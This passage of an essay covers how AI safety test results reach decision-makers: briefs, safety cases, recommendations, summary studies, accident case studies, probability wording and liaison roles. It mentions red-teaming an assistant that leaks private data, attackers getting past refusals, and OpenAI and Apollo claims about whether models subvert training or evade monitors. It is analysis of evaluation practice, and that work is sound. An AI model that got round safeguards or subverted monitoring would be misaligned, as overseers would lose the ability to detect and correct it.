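A reader who saw only the right-hand column would think o1 was about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 knows a lot more chemistry, so it would be more dangerous if someone stole it or found a way past its refusals. A reader who saw only the left-hand column couldn't tell o1 from GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they admit are arbitrary. Under those limits, o1 seemed suitable for release through OpenAI's own servers if the company kept the model itself secure. GPT-4o exceeded both limits and needed stronger safeguards. The exercise shows how to combine the two results, but it is not a safety assessment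 of those models. A skilled attacker may still get a model to answer a request that it refuses when asked plainly.

Company policies are another reason to report results both with and without safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Leaders need the results without safeguards to see which rule applies, and the results with safeguards to see whether the company has met it.

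The same goes for the office assistant. If engineers add a filter that blocks the training-exercise method, and the expert then fails in all 100 attempts, the revised brief should include both results, "18 of 20 without the filter, 0 of 100 with it". The committee could then see that the filter provides all the protection, and ask who would notice if it stopped working. If they saw only "0 of 100", they might think the assistant had learned not to reveal private data.

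### Safety cases

A brief may be enough for an office assistant. For a system that could do much more harm, a decision-maker may want a complete *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to decisions about developing an AI system, including training, and about deploying it.

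A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, then gives the evidence for each and states the assumptions. For the office assistant, the main claim might be that no user can obtain data they have no permission to see. It could rest on three smaller claims: the filter blocks every known method, the testers searched widely enough that an unknown method would be hard to find, and monitoring would stop a leak before it became serious. This case currently fails because the expert's method works and there is no filter. After the fix, the second claim would be the hardest to defend, since 100 failed attempts by one expert don't show what other people might invent.

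A safety case differs from a brief mainly in that the team has to show the system is safe enough to deploy, not just report what it found. A team that ran few tests may have little to report, so its brief could be short and reassuring. In a safety case, missing tests leave a visible gap in the argument, which should help after a hurried evaluation.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026, the day it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings complications nobody has seen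 before.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes the procedure in more detail. The documentation must cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors what the model does. Someone else on the team then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and gives their own estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. The reviewers include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and safety counts in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

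The individual veto makes clear writing more important, because the argument has to satisfy the most sceptical reviewer. A voting committee may approve an unclear argument because most members trust the author. The compulsory dissent is also sensible, because a junior employee doesn't need much courage to object when assigned to do so. But someone whose job is to find fault may raise points they don't believe, so the reader should still be able to see which disagreements are sincere, like the one over the office assistant.

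The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator behind thezvi called the full list a great improvement if OpenAI really implements it, but doubted that it would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to both the board and technical staff.

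On November 18 OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. Its outside assessors are supposed to complement them, and the work it has given Apollo Research shows what the claims in a safety case can look like. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims depend on one another, which four separate test scores might not reveal even if each looked good. If monitors can't detect that reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence, because an attempt could have gone unnoticed.

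### Should testers recommend a decision?

The brief on the office assistant lists three options without choosing one. Some people would consider that proper restraint, and others would think the testers had left the job unfinished.

One argument for describing the risk without recommending a decision is that testers understand the data leak but may have no idea what the three customers' contracts are worth or what a delay would do to the company. Testers who want a delay might also call the severity "high" when they would otherwise have called it "moderate", and an executive who suspects this may discount their findings as well as their recommendation. An executive can also use a recommendation to avoid blame, telling the board after a leak that the testers had approved the release.

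ODNI's ICD 203 seems to support this view, but less strongly than it first appears. It forbids analysts from letting a policy preference influence their judgement. This rules out exaggerating the severity of a finding to delay deployment, but it doesn't obviously rule out an honest assessment followed by a clearly separate recommendation.

The argument for recommending an option is that an executive may not know which one solves the problem. The testers understand that option 2 protects customer records because it keeps the assistant from accessing them. Someone without technical training might think a warning message would work as well. A finding without a proposed response is also easy to postpone, especially a few days before launch. If leaders reject a written recommendation, there is a record of their decision.

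Palia and colleagues side with recommending. Every TDRR has to end with a short statement of what the evidence supports, what it leaves open and what the company should do. For the assistant, it might read:

> The evidence from the version we tested contradicts the claim that users can obtain only data they have permission to see. It does not show how the email search behaves. Because a Monday release depends on the permission claim, we recommend delaying it by two weeks and reviewing it again after 100 attempts on the corrected version.

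This is clear, and the recommendation follows from the evidence if the reader accepts that the release depends on the claim. The committee might not accept that, and could decide that a known leak is tolerable for a few weeks if only customers' own staff can exploit it. That would probably be a bad decision, but the tests can't show that it is wrong.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because the group only recommends, it can be frank without taking over the decision, provided that leaders give reasons when they overrule it.

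For most releases, a conditional recommendation after the findings probably works best. The decision-maker can choose the aim, and testers are well placed to judge which option would achieve it. If company policy already sets a limit, the testers can apply it and name the person who may grant an exception. If it doesn't, they shouldn't invent one to make their advice look more objective. The brief on the office assistant could end with this recommendation: "If the committee will not accept a known way to extract customer data, we recommend option 3. If it must keep Monday's date, option 2 is the only one that protects the records."

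## What summaries improve and what they lose

The brief on the office assistant leaves out almost everything the testers recorded, in the hope that a committee will understand one page better than 2,000 transcripts. Researchers have studied whether summaries help readers, mostly in medicine and international development. Some measured whether readers understood a summary, and others measured whether it changed what people believed or did. Readers can understand a summary without changing their beliefs or actions.

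### Understanding

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and weighs them together. Some reviews include a *summary-of-findings table*, which lists the main outcomes, the risk with and without treatment, and the quality of the evidence. Sharp, Awang Baki and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, found five randomised trials of such tables and other short formats. The trials tested them on people who might help write clinical guidelines, such as doctors, researchers and patient representatives.

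| Trial | Readers | Comparison | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbaum, first trial (2010) | 72 health professionals | Review with or without a table | 60% with a table and 56% without found the main findings easy to understand |
| Rosenbaum, second trial (2010) | 33 staff of Cochrane, which publishes reviews | Review with or without a table | Large gains on two questions about risk, no clear gain on two others |
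| Carrasco-Labra (2016) | 284 health professionals, researchers and guideline developers | New or existing design of table | Large gains on two of seven questions |
| Opiyo (2013) | 70 people at a Kenyan guideline workshop | Plain review, review with a table, or graded summary | No significant difference |
| Buljan (2018) | 99 patient representatives and 64 doctors | Infographic or plain-language text | No significant difference |

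Sharp and colleagues count the first three trials as showing improvement. That is a generous reading of Rosenbaum's first trial, where readers given a table found the results more accessible but were hardly more likely to call them easy to understand.

In the second trial, 87% of readers with a table could give the risk for treated patients, compared with 11% of those without one. The trial had 33 people, so those percentages probably stand for 13 readers out of 15 and 2 out of 18. Readers with a table also found the risk for untreated patients in an average of 1.5 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for those without one. The table mainly helped readers find a number it displayed, and made no clear difference to whether they could identify the important outcomes.

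Buljan's readers much preferred the infographic to the text. Patient representatives gave the infographic a median of 33 out of 50 for reading experience and the text 22.5, but those who read the infographic and those who read the text both scored 7 out of 10 on knowledge. A company that asks its executives whether they like a new style of brief may therefore learn very little about whether they understand it.

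The readers in the Kenyan trial most resemble a release committee, because they were about to make recommendations. *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results* reports that each participant received one topic in each of the three formats a month before the workshop and answered questions on its first day. Neither of the new formats significantly improved understanding, but the graded summary made information about the quality of the evidence clearer and easier to access.

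These trials support putting the few numbers that matter in one visible place. They are less useful for choosing those numbers for an AI system. A medical table can list deaths or infections, but a release committee may need to know about a feature that nobody tested. The trials also asked readers questions with known answers, and readers had nothing to lose by answering correctly.

### Belief and action

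In 2011 two development research organisations, 3ie and the Institute of Development Studies, tested a policy brief on 807 people. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) reports that the organisations emailed invitations to over 75,000 people, so those who took part were unusually willing. Most worked on agriculture or nutrition, and about 80% had at least a master's degree.

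The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. The first received a three-page brief on whether farming projects, such as home gardens, improve children's nutrition. Its main message was that the evidence was weak. The second got the same brief with an opinion piece by a named expert, and the third got that opinion piece without a named author. The fourth received a brief on another subject, as a placebo.

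Compared with the placebo, the brief raised the share of people with an opinion on the strength of the evidence by 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the type of project. It had no significant overall effect on how strong people thought the evidence was. On a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), people who formed their first opinion of bio-fortified crops during the study rated the evidence at 1.9. Those who already had an opinion lowered their rating only from 2.7 to 2.4.

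People who started with the most faith in these projects found the brief more convincing than others did, but mostly kept their faith. An executive who praises the testers' report may likewise be holding on to their original view.

The nutrition brief also had little effect on what readers did. Readers of the named expert's opinion were more likely to say they would pass on the brief or its message. A week later, though, people who had read any version of the brief were no more likely than the placebo group to report having changed a policy. Only 26% of those who had planned to read the full study said they had.

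By then only 262 of the 807 were still responding, and the researchers had to rely on their own accounts of what they had done. The brief also gave its readers little to act on, because it largely concluded that nobody knew enough. A committee with a launch on Monday has to make a decision, so a brief could easily have more effect there. The result about prior beliefs seems more likely to apply to launch decisions, because executives who have spent months preparing a launch usually have a view before they read a brief.

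### Handovers between doctors

The best evidence that structured communication reduces harm comes from hospitals. At the end of a shift, doctors brief their replacements on each patient, and an omission can be dangerous. I-PASS is a fixed order for this conversation: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness (what might go wrong and what to do about it), and synthesis by the receiver (the incoming doctor repeats back the main points).

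Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff format in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. Unlike the reading trials, this study measured what happened to patients. But hospitals introduced the five steps along with other changes, so the result does not show how much the format itself contributed.

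A later study of 705 handovers, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), found better communication but no detectable benefit to patients. Eight of nine handover elements were notably better after 18 months, while readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Complications such as blood clots in the lung are fairly rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

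A standard form can't be assumed to reduce bad releases by the 23% seen in medical handoffs. Doctors hand over patients constantly, usually to someone with similar training who starts treating them at once. A company makes few major release decisions, and the harm from a bad one may appear months later. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises doubts about whether the benefit extends even to more experienced doctors and other medical settings.

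The last step of I-PASS is easy to adopt, though. Before a vote, the chair could ask each executive to state the main finding in their own words, which would quickly show whether anyone had misread it.

### The Columbia slides

In January 2003 a piece of foam weighing about 760 grams broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing quickly prepared three reports, totaling 28 slides, for NASA on the possible damage. NASA went ahead with the return to Earth. The damaged wing overheated, the shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

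Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, analysed the slides. He wrote that they gave mixed readings of the threat and often put doubts and uncertainties in lower-level bullets, away from the highlighted executive summaries (quoted in Wadler, 2013, *Professional Issues Assessment 3*). According to *Death by PowerPoint*, the title of one now notorious slide gave a reassuring account of the test data, although the foam had hit the wing with a force far outside the test conditions.

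That limit should have changed the message, because tests that did not cover a strike like this one could not show that the shuttle was safe. A hurried manager who read only the title would have been more confident than the data justified. An author can prevent this by putting the limit in the same sentence as the claim: "The tiles did well in tests, but this strike was far more severe than any we tested."

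The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) considered the slides part of a wider problem. The web post *PowerPoint* quotes the board's view that "key explanations and supporting information are filtered out" as analysis passes from engineers to middle managers to leaders. The board could easily see how a senior manager might read the notorious slide without realising that lives were at stake. It was also surprised to keep receiving slides from NASA officials when it expected technical reports.

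Layout can't be the whole explanation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also reports that NASA had tolerated foam strikes for years without sufficient engineering justification, and that its safety staff did not speak up. Managers had seen earlier shuttles return safely and believed this gave them good reason to expect the same again. The policy-brief experiment suggests that a clearer document might not have changed that expectation. Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* notes that some people disagree with Tufte's analysis, and there is no way to test whether better slides would have changed the outcome.

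### What "likely" means to the reader

A warning can also lose its meaning when every word is kept. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. *Words of estimative probability*, citing a Harvard Business Review article, reports that when he asked members of the Board of National Estimates what they thought it meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. These were specialists in such estimates, so an outside reader was unlikely to know what chance was meant.

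In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent argued for a small set of phrases with agreed odds. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6, according to the version reproduced in Caplan's *Converting Ordinary Language to Probabilities*. Some of Kent's colleagues thought percentages made a subjective judgement look falsely precise, and the proposal did not prevail at the time.

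Giving a range answers most of the colleagues' reasonable objection to single figures. "Between 80% and 95%" shows readers how inexact the estimate is, whereas "very likely" is just as inexact but leaves them to guess the range.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people interpreted expressions of likelihood and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the others. Unfortunately, people who write warnings often use "may", "could" and "possible".

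Official scales have since become routine in American intelligence, but they don't match Kent's. A 90% chance would be "almost certain" on his scale but only "very likely" on the one ODNI uses now. An executive who has worked with one scale could misread a report written with the other, even if both writers were consistent. The safest course is to print the range beside the phrase every time, as the testers did in the office assistant's brief, because readers may not turn to a key at the back.

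Some evidence supports using numbers, though it is mostly about the people who write assessments rather than those who read them. The CIA's *Review War and Chance* reports that a Canadian intelligence body experimented with numerical probabilities "to great effect". It also describes a US forecasting contest in which people with some training in numerical probability forecast events much better than others. The contest did not test whether policymakers understood the forecasts.

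Giving a probability as a number also doesn't clarify a vaguely described event. "An 80–95% chance of a data leak" could mean a leak of one customer's address or of the entire database.

### Several honest edits

Suppose the office assistant's testers send a warning to the chief executive through two managers. The testers write that their expert's method extracted private data in 18 of 20 attempts and that a leak within three months is very likely. The security manager knows that engineers are working on a filter, so she writes, "Testing identified a technique that could expose some customer data. A fix is under way." The vice-president has room for one line about security in his summary, so he writes, "Security testing complete, with one known issue being addressed."

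Both managers wrote something true and had ordinary reasons for the change. But the chief executive cannot tell from what they wrote that the attack usually works or that the fix does not exist yet.

A caveat can easily be lost over several rounds of editing, even if each editor usually keeps it. If three editors each keep it 80% of the time and choose independently, it survives all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In practice, they may all cut the same awkward technical sentence, so a caveat written that way would survive less often.

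The edits also tend to soften the findings. A manager who passes on an alarming claim may have to defend it in a meeting, while one who writes that a problem is "being addressed" is rarely questioned. Edits can exaggerate too, for instance when someone turns an isolated failure into a headline, but managers at a company about to launch a product have more reason to soften than to exaggerate.

### A safety case that assumed safety

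Longer documents can have the same problems. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork.

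People who write a safety case have a conclusion to defend, so they can easily go looking for evidence that supports it. For the office assistant, they could cite 1,976 failed attacks, 60 clean office tasks and perhaps an earlier version that customers had used without complaint. All of this is true, but none of it concerns the untested email search. More evidence of the same kind would make the document longer and more impressive without narrowing that gap.

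Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed the faults of military safety cases of that period, including great length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, "prior assumptions of safety", and audits that checked only the process. His inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". A new name can't do much by itself, but it suggests a better order of work, which is to list the ways the system could cause harm and then ask what evidence rules each one out.

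### Protecting a warning from its editors

The simplest protection is to attach the testers' original paragraph, unedited, to every later summary. The vice-president can still write a one-line summary, but the chief executive can compare it with what the testers said. A tester who disagrees with the summary should be able to add a signed dissent that managers may answer but not rewrite. Readers then know whom to question, though signing can also expose a junior employee.

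Access to the underlying record is useful for the same reason, but few readers will consult it. Beynon and colleagues' participants were educated volunteers, and about three-quarters of those who meant to read the full study had not done so a week later. Busy executives will probably do no better. It makes more sense to assign one person to read the record for the committee.

That person is a challenger, who tries to prove the main judgement wrong and reports directly to the committee. The two accidents show how this role can fail. NASA's safety staff were supposed to act as a check but stayed silent. The Nimrod team had an independent adviser, but the safety case still missed the key dangers. A challenger therefore needs a duty to report, some protection from the people running the launch, and enough time to look for dangers that the authors left out instead of only checking that every section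 has a signature.

This advice rests on accident investigations, which are weaker evidence than the trials of tables and handovers. Investigators study organisations where something went badly wrong, so they can't say how many others had similar slides and managers but no accident.

### Summaries written by AI models

A company with thousands of transcripts may use a language model to write the first draft of the brief. The model can process every transcript, and no manager will read them all. But recent studies in medicine, science and law suggest that the model will leave things out and may state the rest too broadly.

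*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the scientific texts they came from. The summaries came from ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the summaries dropped a quantity ("75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

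Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Summaries by the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Setting a model's randomness to zero made broad conclusions 76% less likely.

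People overstate research too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries with how experts had summarised the same articles for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

Not all of these changes are mistakes. "The drug reduces pain" may be reasonable if the trial was good. The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true. But in a release brief, the same kind of change could turn "we saw no unsafe action in 60 office tasks" into "the assistant performs office tasks safely".

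Omissions appear to be more common than inventions. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) describe omissions as the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) examined answers to 75 questions about research papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made no fabrications or distortions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro made 68 omissions. The larger models omitted more than the smaller ones, and the models tended to omit the same information, so a second model's summary may not include what the first left out.

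The balance between omissions and errors depends on the task. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) tested 30 models on decisions about cancer patients, which is harder than plain summarising. During the initial investigation, the models omitted 33.4% of the decisions that the scoring guide expected and got 0.3% wrong. When they had to determine how far a cancer had spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 got 29.4% and 27.9% of those decisions wrong. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra but newer than any model in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, and the cancer results do not show whether they still overgeneralise.

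An omission is hard to catch without the source because the remaining text can be entirely correct. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI models on Korean court work, the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted a flawed summary of a Supreme Court ruling. The court had held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The summary gave this conclusion correctly but left out the court's rebuttal of the lower court's reasoning. A model asked to check a brief on a risky system could likewise accept one that is accurate but incomplete.

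A person who knows the tests can guard against this by listing the facts the brief must contain before reading the model's draft. Lin and colleagues automated a similar check. Their software, trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, predicts which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would have included and flags any that the AI summary lacks. The process took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. AI developers have far fewer release briefs to train on than hospitals have old summaries, and software trained on those briefs would probably miss a danger that no earlier model had posed.

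## People who carry findings between testers and decision-makers

A written brief can't cover questions its author didn't expect. If the chief executive reads about the office assistant on Wednesday night and wonders whether one customer could see another's data, someone has to find out before Thursday's vote. Companies can give this work to a liaison, who needs to start long before the brief is written.

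Suppose the liaison learns in October that the committee will meet on 12 November and that the release version will include email search. He tells the testers, who would otherwise spend their time on a version without it. He also asks the chief executive what would stop the launch, and learns that rude replies would be embarrassing but a leak between two customers would be unacceptable. The testers can test for such a leak by logging in as a clerk at one company and trying to get another's records. The liaison delivers the results two days before the meeting and finds answers to the committee's questions. After the vote, he tells the testers what the committee decided and why. Otherwise, they never learn which results mattered and may run the same unhelpful tests before the next launch.

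Several other jobs resemble this one, and combining them with it causes problems.

| Role | What the person does | Risk if the liaison does it too |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Produces and interprets results | He defends his own tests when someone questions them |
| Advocate | Argues for an outcome | Listeners discount the findings along with the argument |
| Approver | Makes the decision | He stops looking for facts that would reopen it |
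| Compliance officer | Checks that the company followed its rules | He treats a completed form as proof that the executive understood |

Formal roles in company policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, also differ from a liaison because they involve making or recommending decisions. A small company may have to give one person two of these jobs, and that person should at least tell listeners which one they are doing at the time.

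### The intelligence briefer

The President's Daily Brief is a collection of intelligence reports for the US president and a few senior officials. Each official has a briefer who presents it in person. In the CIA's *A Day in the Life of a PDB Briefer*, an officer who briefs a cabinet secretary describes his routine. He wakes at 1am and checks whether the secretary's schedule has changed, because that could affect which reports are useful. He has usually chosen the reports by 4am. He compares the preparation to mastering about 20 graduate essays on unrelated subjects in three hours, then reducing them to a 15-minute talk.

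Briefers usually know only one or two regions well, so from 5am the analysts who wrote the reports come in to explain them. The analysts can also add new information and address lingering questions, according to The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President’s Daily Brief*. At the 8am briefing, the briefer notes the secretary's reactions and any questions he can't answer. He shares the reactions with other briefers at about 9:30 and spends the rest of his working day getting answers from analysts for the next briefing.

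Caveats already get lost as findings pass from testers to decision-makers, and a liaison adds another person who could drop them. The briefer reduces that risk by hearing from the authors the same morning and bringing their reports with him, so the secretary can read the original wording. A liaison at an AI company could do the same by talking to the testers just before the meeting and handing over their brief unedited.

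The daily meeting is harder to copy. A briefer learns what an official worries about by seeing them every morning, but a liaison who appears only before a major launch knows almost nothing about those concerns. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, published a proposal to give a company's chief executive a daily briefer, who would cover everything from cyber intrusions to staff retention. That seems excessive for test results alone, but a short weekly meeting during testing would give the executive some practice at reading them.

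None of this works if the decision-maker doesn't attend. The Cipher Brief cites a Politico report that President Trump attended only 12 of these briefings between his inauguration in January 2025 and early May. The CIA's profile is also a promotional account by someone who likes his job. It describes well how briefing works but is not evidence that briefing improves officials' decisions.

### How close a liaison should get

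Someone who works with a launch team every day learns exactly what the team needs to know, but may start to want the launch. Keeping more distance makes that influence less likely, though they may then carefully answer a question the team is no longer asking. Intelligence officers have argued about how close to be to decision-makers since 1949, when Sherman Kent, who later proposed the scale of probability words, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*.

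Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* describes the argument and its aftermath. Kent had led wartime researchers whose unit moved to the State Department in 1945. He resigned after the department scattered them among the offices that made policy. He expected that policymakers who managed analysts directly would use them as operational staff, occupy them with trivial questions and let research standards slip. Good management could limit those problems, but Kent saw no cure for analysts who adjusted their conclusions to suit the boss. He therefore wanted a separate organisation that constantly sought guidance from the people it served. He conceded that analysts were in more danger of being too far from policy than too close.

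Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had also worked in intelligence, reviewed the book that year and thought Kent had misunderstood the job. He said Kent treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" that analysts only had to read out. Kendall argued that leaders wanted to change the future, so they needed to know which parts of it they could influence. A forecast that General de Gaulle would take power in six months was much less useful to them than a list of the factors that would decide whether he did, and how outsiders could affect those factors. Kendall predicted that analysts who kept out of domestic politics would never discuss alternatives to current policy and would end up serving mid-level planners instead of elected leaders.

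Kendall's point applies even more strongly to AI than to foreign affairs, because a company controls its own product. A liaison who says "A leak is very likely within three months" gives the chief executive a useful forecast. The liaison can also show the chief executive what to change by explaining that a leak is very likely if the assistant can open customer records, but that this method can't expose them otherwise. To do that, the liaison has to know which changes are still possible before the launch.

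Kent's worry about pressure also applies, and it grew as he aged. According to Davis, Kent later warned that analysts who went downtown to see policymakers would "begin to serve power rather than truth". By then, distance from policymakers had also caused problems. Under President Eisenhower, regular meetings gave analysts a fixed occasion for their reports. President Kennedy worked less formally, and the reports often came too late. In the early 1960s the CIA also moved its headquarters to the Virginia suburbs, further from the officials it served. Many analysts came to assume that good work would attract attention on its own. In the 1980s Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis, wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers", and experienced analysts in Davis's classes cited Kent to resist him.

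Critics of keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers suspect that the distance mainly suits the analysts. The CIA journal article *Synthesizing with Clients* finds no suggestion that policymakers in the early Cold War ever worried about analysts getting too close, and concludes that the fear seems to have come entirely from the analysts. A 2023 paper from fp21, a foreign policy think tank, discusses putting the two groups in the same offices. But policymakers' lack of concern is weak evidence that closeness is safe, since an official who receives convenient analysis has little reason to complain.

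People can cite Iraq both for and against close contact between analysts and policymakers. The introduction to a CIA compendium on the subject mentions charges that politics distorted the intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons, which critics treat as a sign that analysts had come too close to policymakers. New Paradigms Forum's *Relations Between Intelligence Analysts and Policymakers* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the separate question of Iraq's links to terrorists. It says sceptical officials pressed analysts for their reasons, accepted that there was no evidence for the sweeping links they had suspected, and trusted the resulting work more. Pressing a briefer for reasons is different from demanding another conclusion, but a junior briefer may find it hard to tell which is happening.

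Lamanna's (2011) dissertation comparing Britain and the United States suggests that the right distance between intelligence analysts and policymakers depends on how much people gain by distorting the analysis. Scholars have found that the two groups work much more closely in Britain. Lamanna attributes the greater distance in the United States to stronger incentives to politicise intelligence, which make it more important to remove the opportunity. If that is right, an AI company whose test results could delay a valuable launch has good reason to keep some distance between its testers and the people who decide on deployment.

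Davis thought the two approaches could be combined, for instance by lending analysts to policy offices for short periods. A company could do something similar by keeping testers independent and sending the liaison to launch meetings. The product team should not decide the liaison's bonus or promotion, and the liaison could change jobs every year or two, as briefers do. Alternatively, a company could embed evaluators who remain employees of an outside organisation. Nobody has tested these arrangements against each other, and the intelligence debate rests mostly on the experience of people who took part in it.

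### Trials of knowledge brokers

Public health has better evidence, because researchers there have run randomised trials. A knowledge broker connects researchers with people who might use their work, and helps those people find, interpret and apply it. Many Canadian organisations had adopted the role on little more than anecdotal evidence. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) then tested it on programmes to promote healthy weight in children, in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation*.

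The researchers invited all 141 public health departments in Canada, and 108 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 36 departments to each of three groups for a year. The first group could use a website of research reviews with short summaries. The second got the website and seven weekly emails, each linking to a review relevant to the manager's current decisions. The third got the website, the emails and a broker, who called or wrote at least monthly, offered a site visit and ran workshops.

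The main measure was how far managers said they had used research in a recent decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. All the groups improved somewhat, with no significant difference between them. The researchers also counted how many of 11 policies and practices with good evidence each department was using. These are the model's estimates:

| Group | Number in use at the start | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|
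| Website only | 6.5 | −0.3 |
| Website and emails | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Website, emails and broker | 6.5 | −0.5 |

The departments that received emails but had no broker gained about 1.7 more than those with only the website (95% interval 0.4 to 3.0). They had started about one behind, so part of the gain may have been catching up. The departments with a broker received the same emails but did no better than those with only the website.

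That last result is strange, because adding a broker should not cancel the benefit of an email. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker's many activities may have diluted the message, or that time spent on training slowed decisions down. One full-time broker also had to serve 30 departments, and only about 70% of the departments in that group received the full service. The result also depended on how much a department valued research. Where managers said it was valued little, the broker group improved most, but where it was valued highly, the email group improved greatly and the broker group may have got worse.

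A later trial in Australia and New Zealand also did not find a benefit from using a broker. Sarkies, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination*, randomised 45 hospitals or hospital networks that were deciding how much weekend physiotherapy and similar care to provide. One group carried on as usual, another received written recommendations, and the third received the recommendations and a broker who worked mainly through webinars. Three organisations that received only the recommendations moved partly into line with them, while none with a broker did.

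This trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers wanted 25 organisations in each group but got between 14 and 16, and over half of those with a broker already followed part of the advice at the start. Only two of the 14 took part in more than two webinars, and the most common reason for not participating was that managers wanted to make the decision internally. Sarkies and colleagues also cite a trial by Minian and colleagues, in which a remote broker did no better than generic emails at getting clinics to add mood support to a programme for quitting smoking.

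Some evidence points the other way. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which matches researchers with congressional offices in the United States, and reports that a randomised trial found an effect on the use of research in legislation. In the earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and other help, whereas the Australian managers mostly wanted to be left alone. *Creating conditions for effective knowledge brokering* (Burns, Currie and colleagues, 2022) likewise starts from the observation that brokers achieve little in organisations that are unreceptive to them.

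For an AI company, the Canadian trial is mainly a reason to get the written brief right before hiring someone to explain it. If the emails worked, it was because each concerned a decision its reader was making. But the trials tested outsiders who promoted settled research over a year, not an employee explaining a disputed result three days before a launch, when a reader may have questions that no email anticipated. In the trials, a decision also counted as good if it followed the researchers' advice, but a liaison could do excellent work even if the company released the product against that advice.

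### "Bridging work" in AI companies

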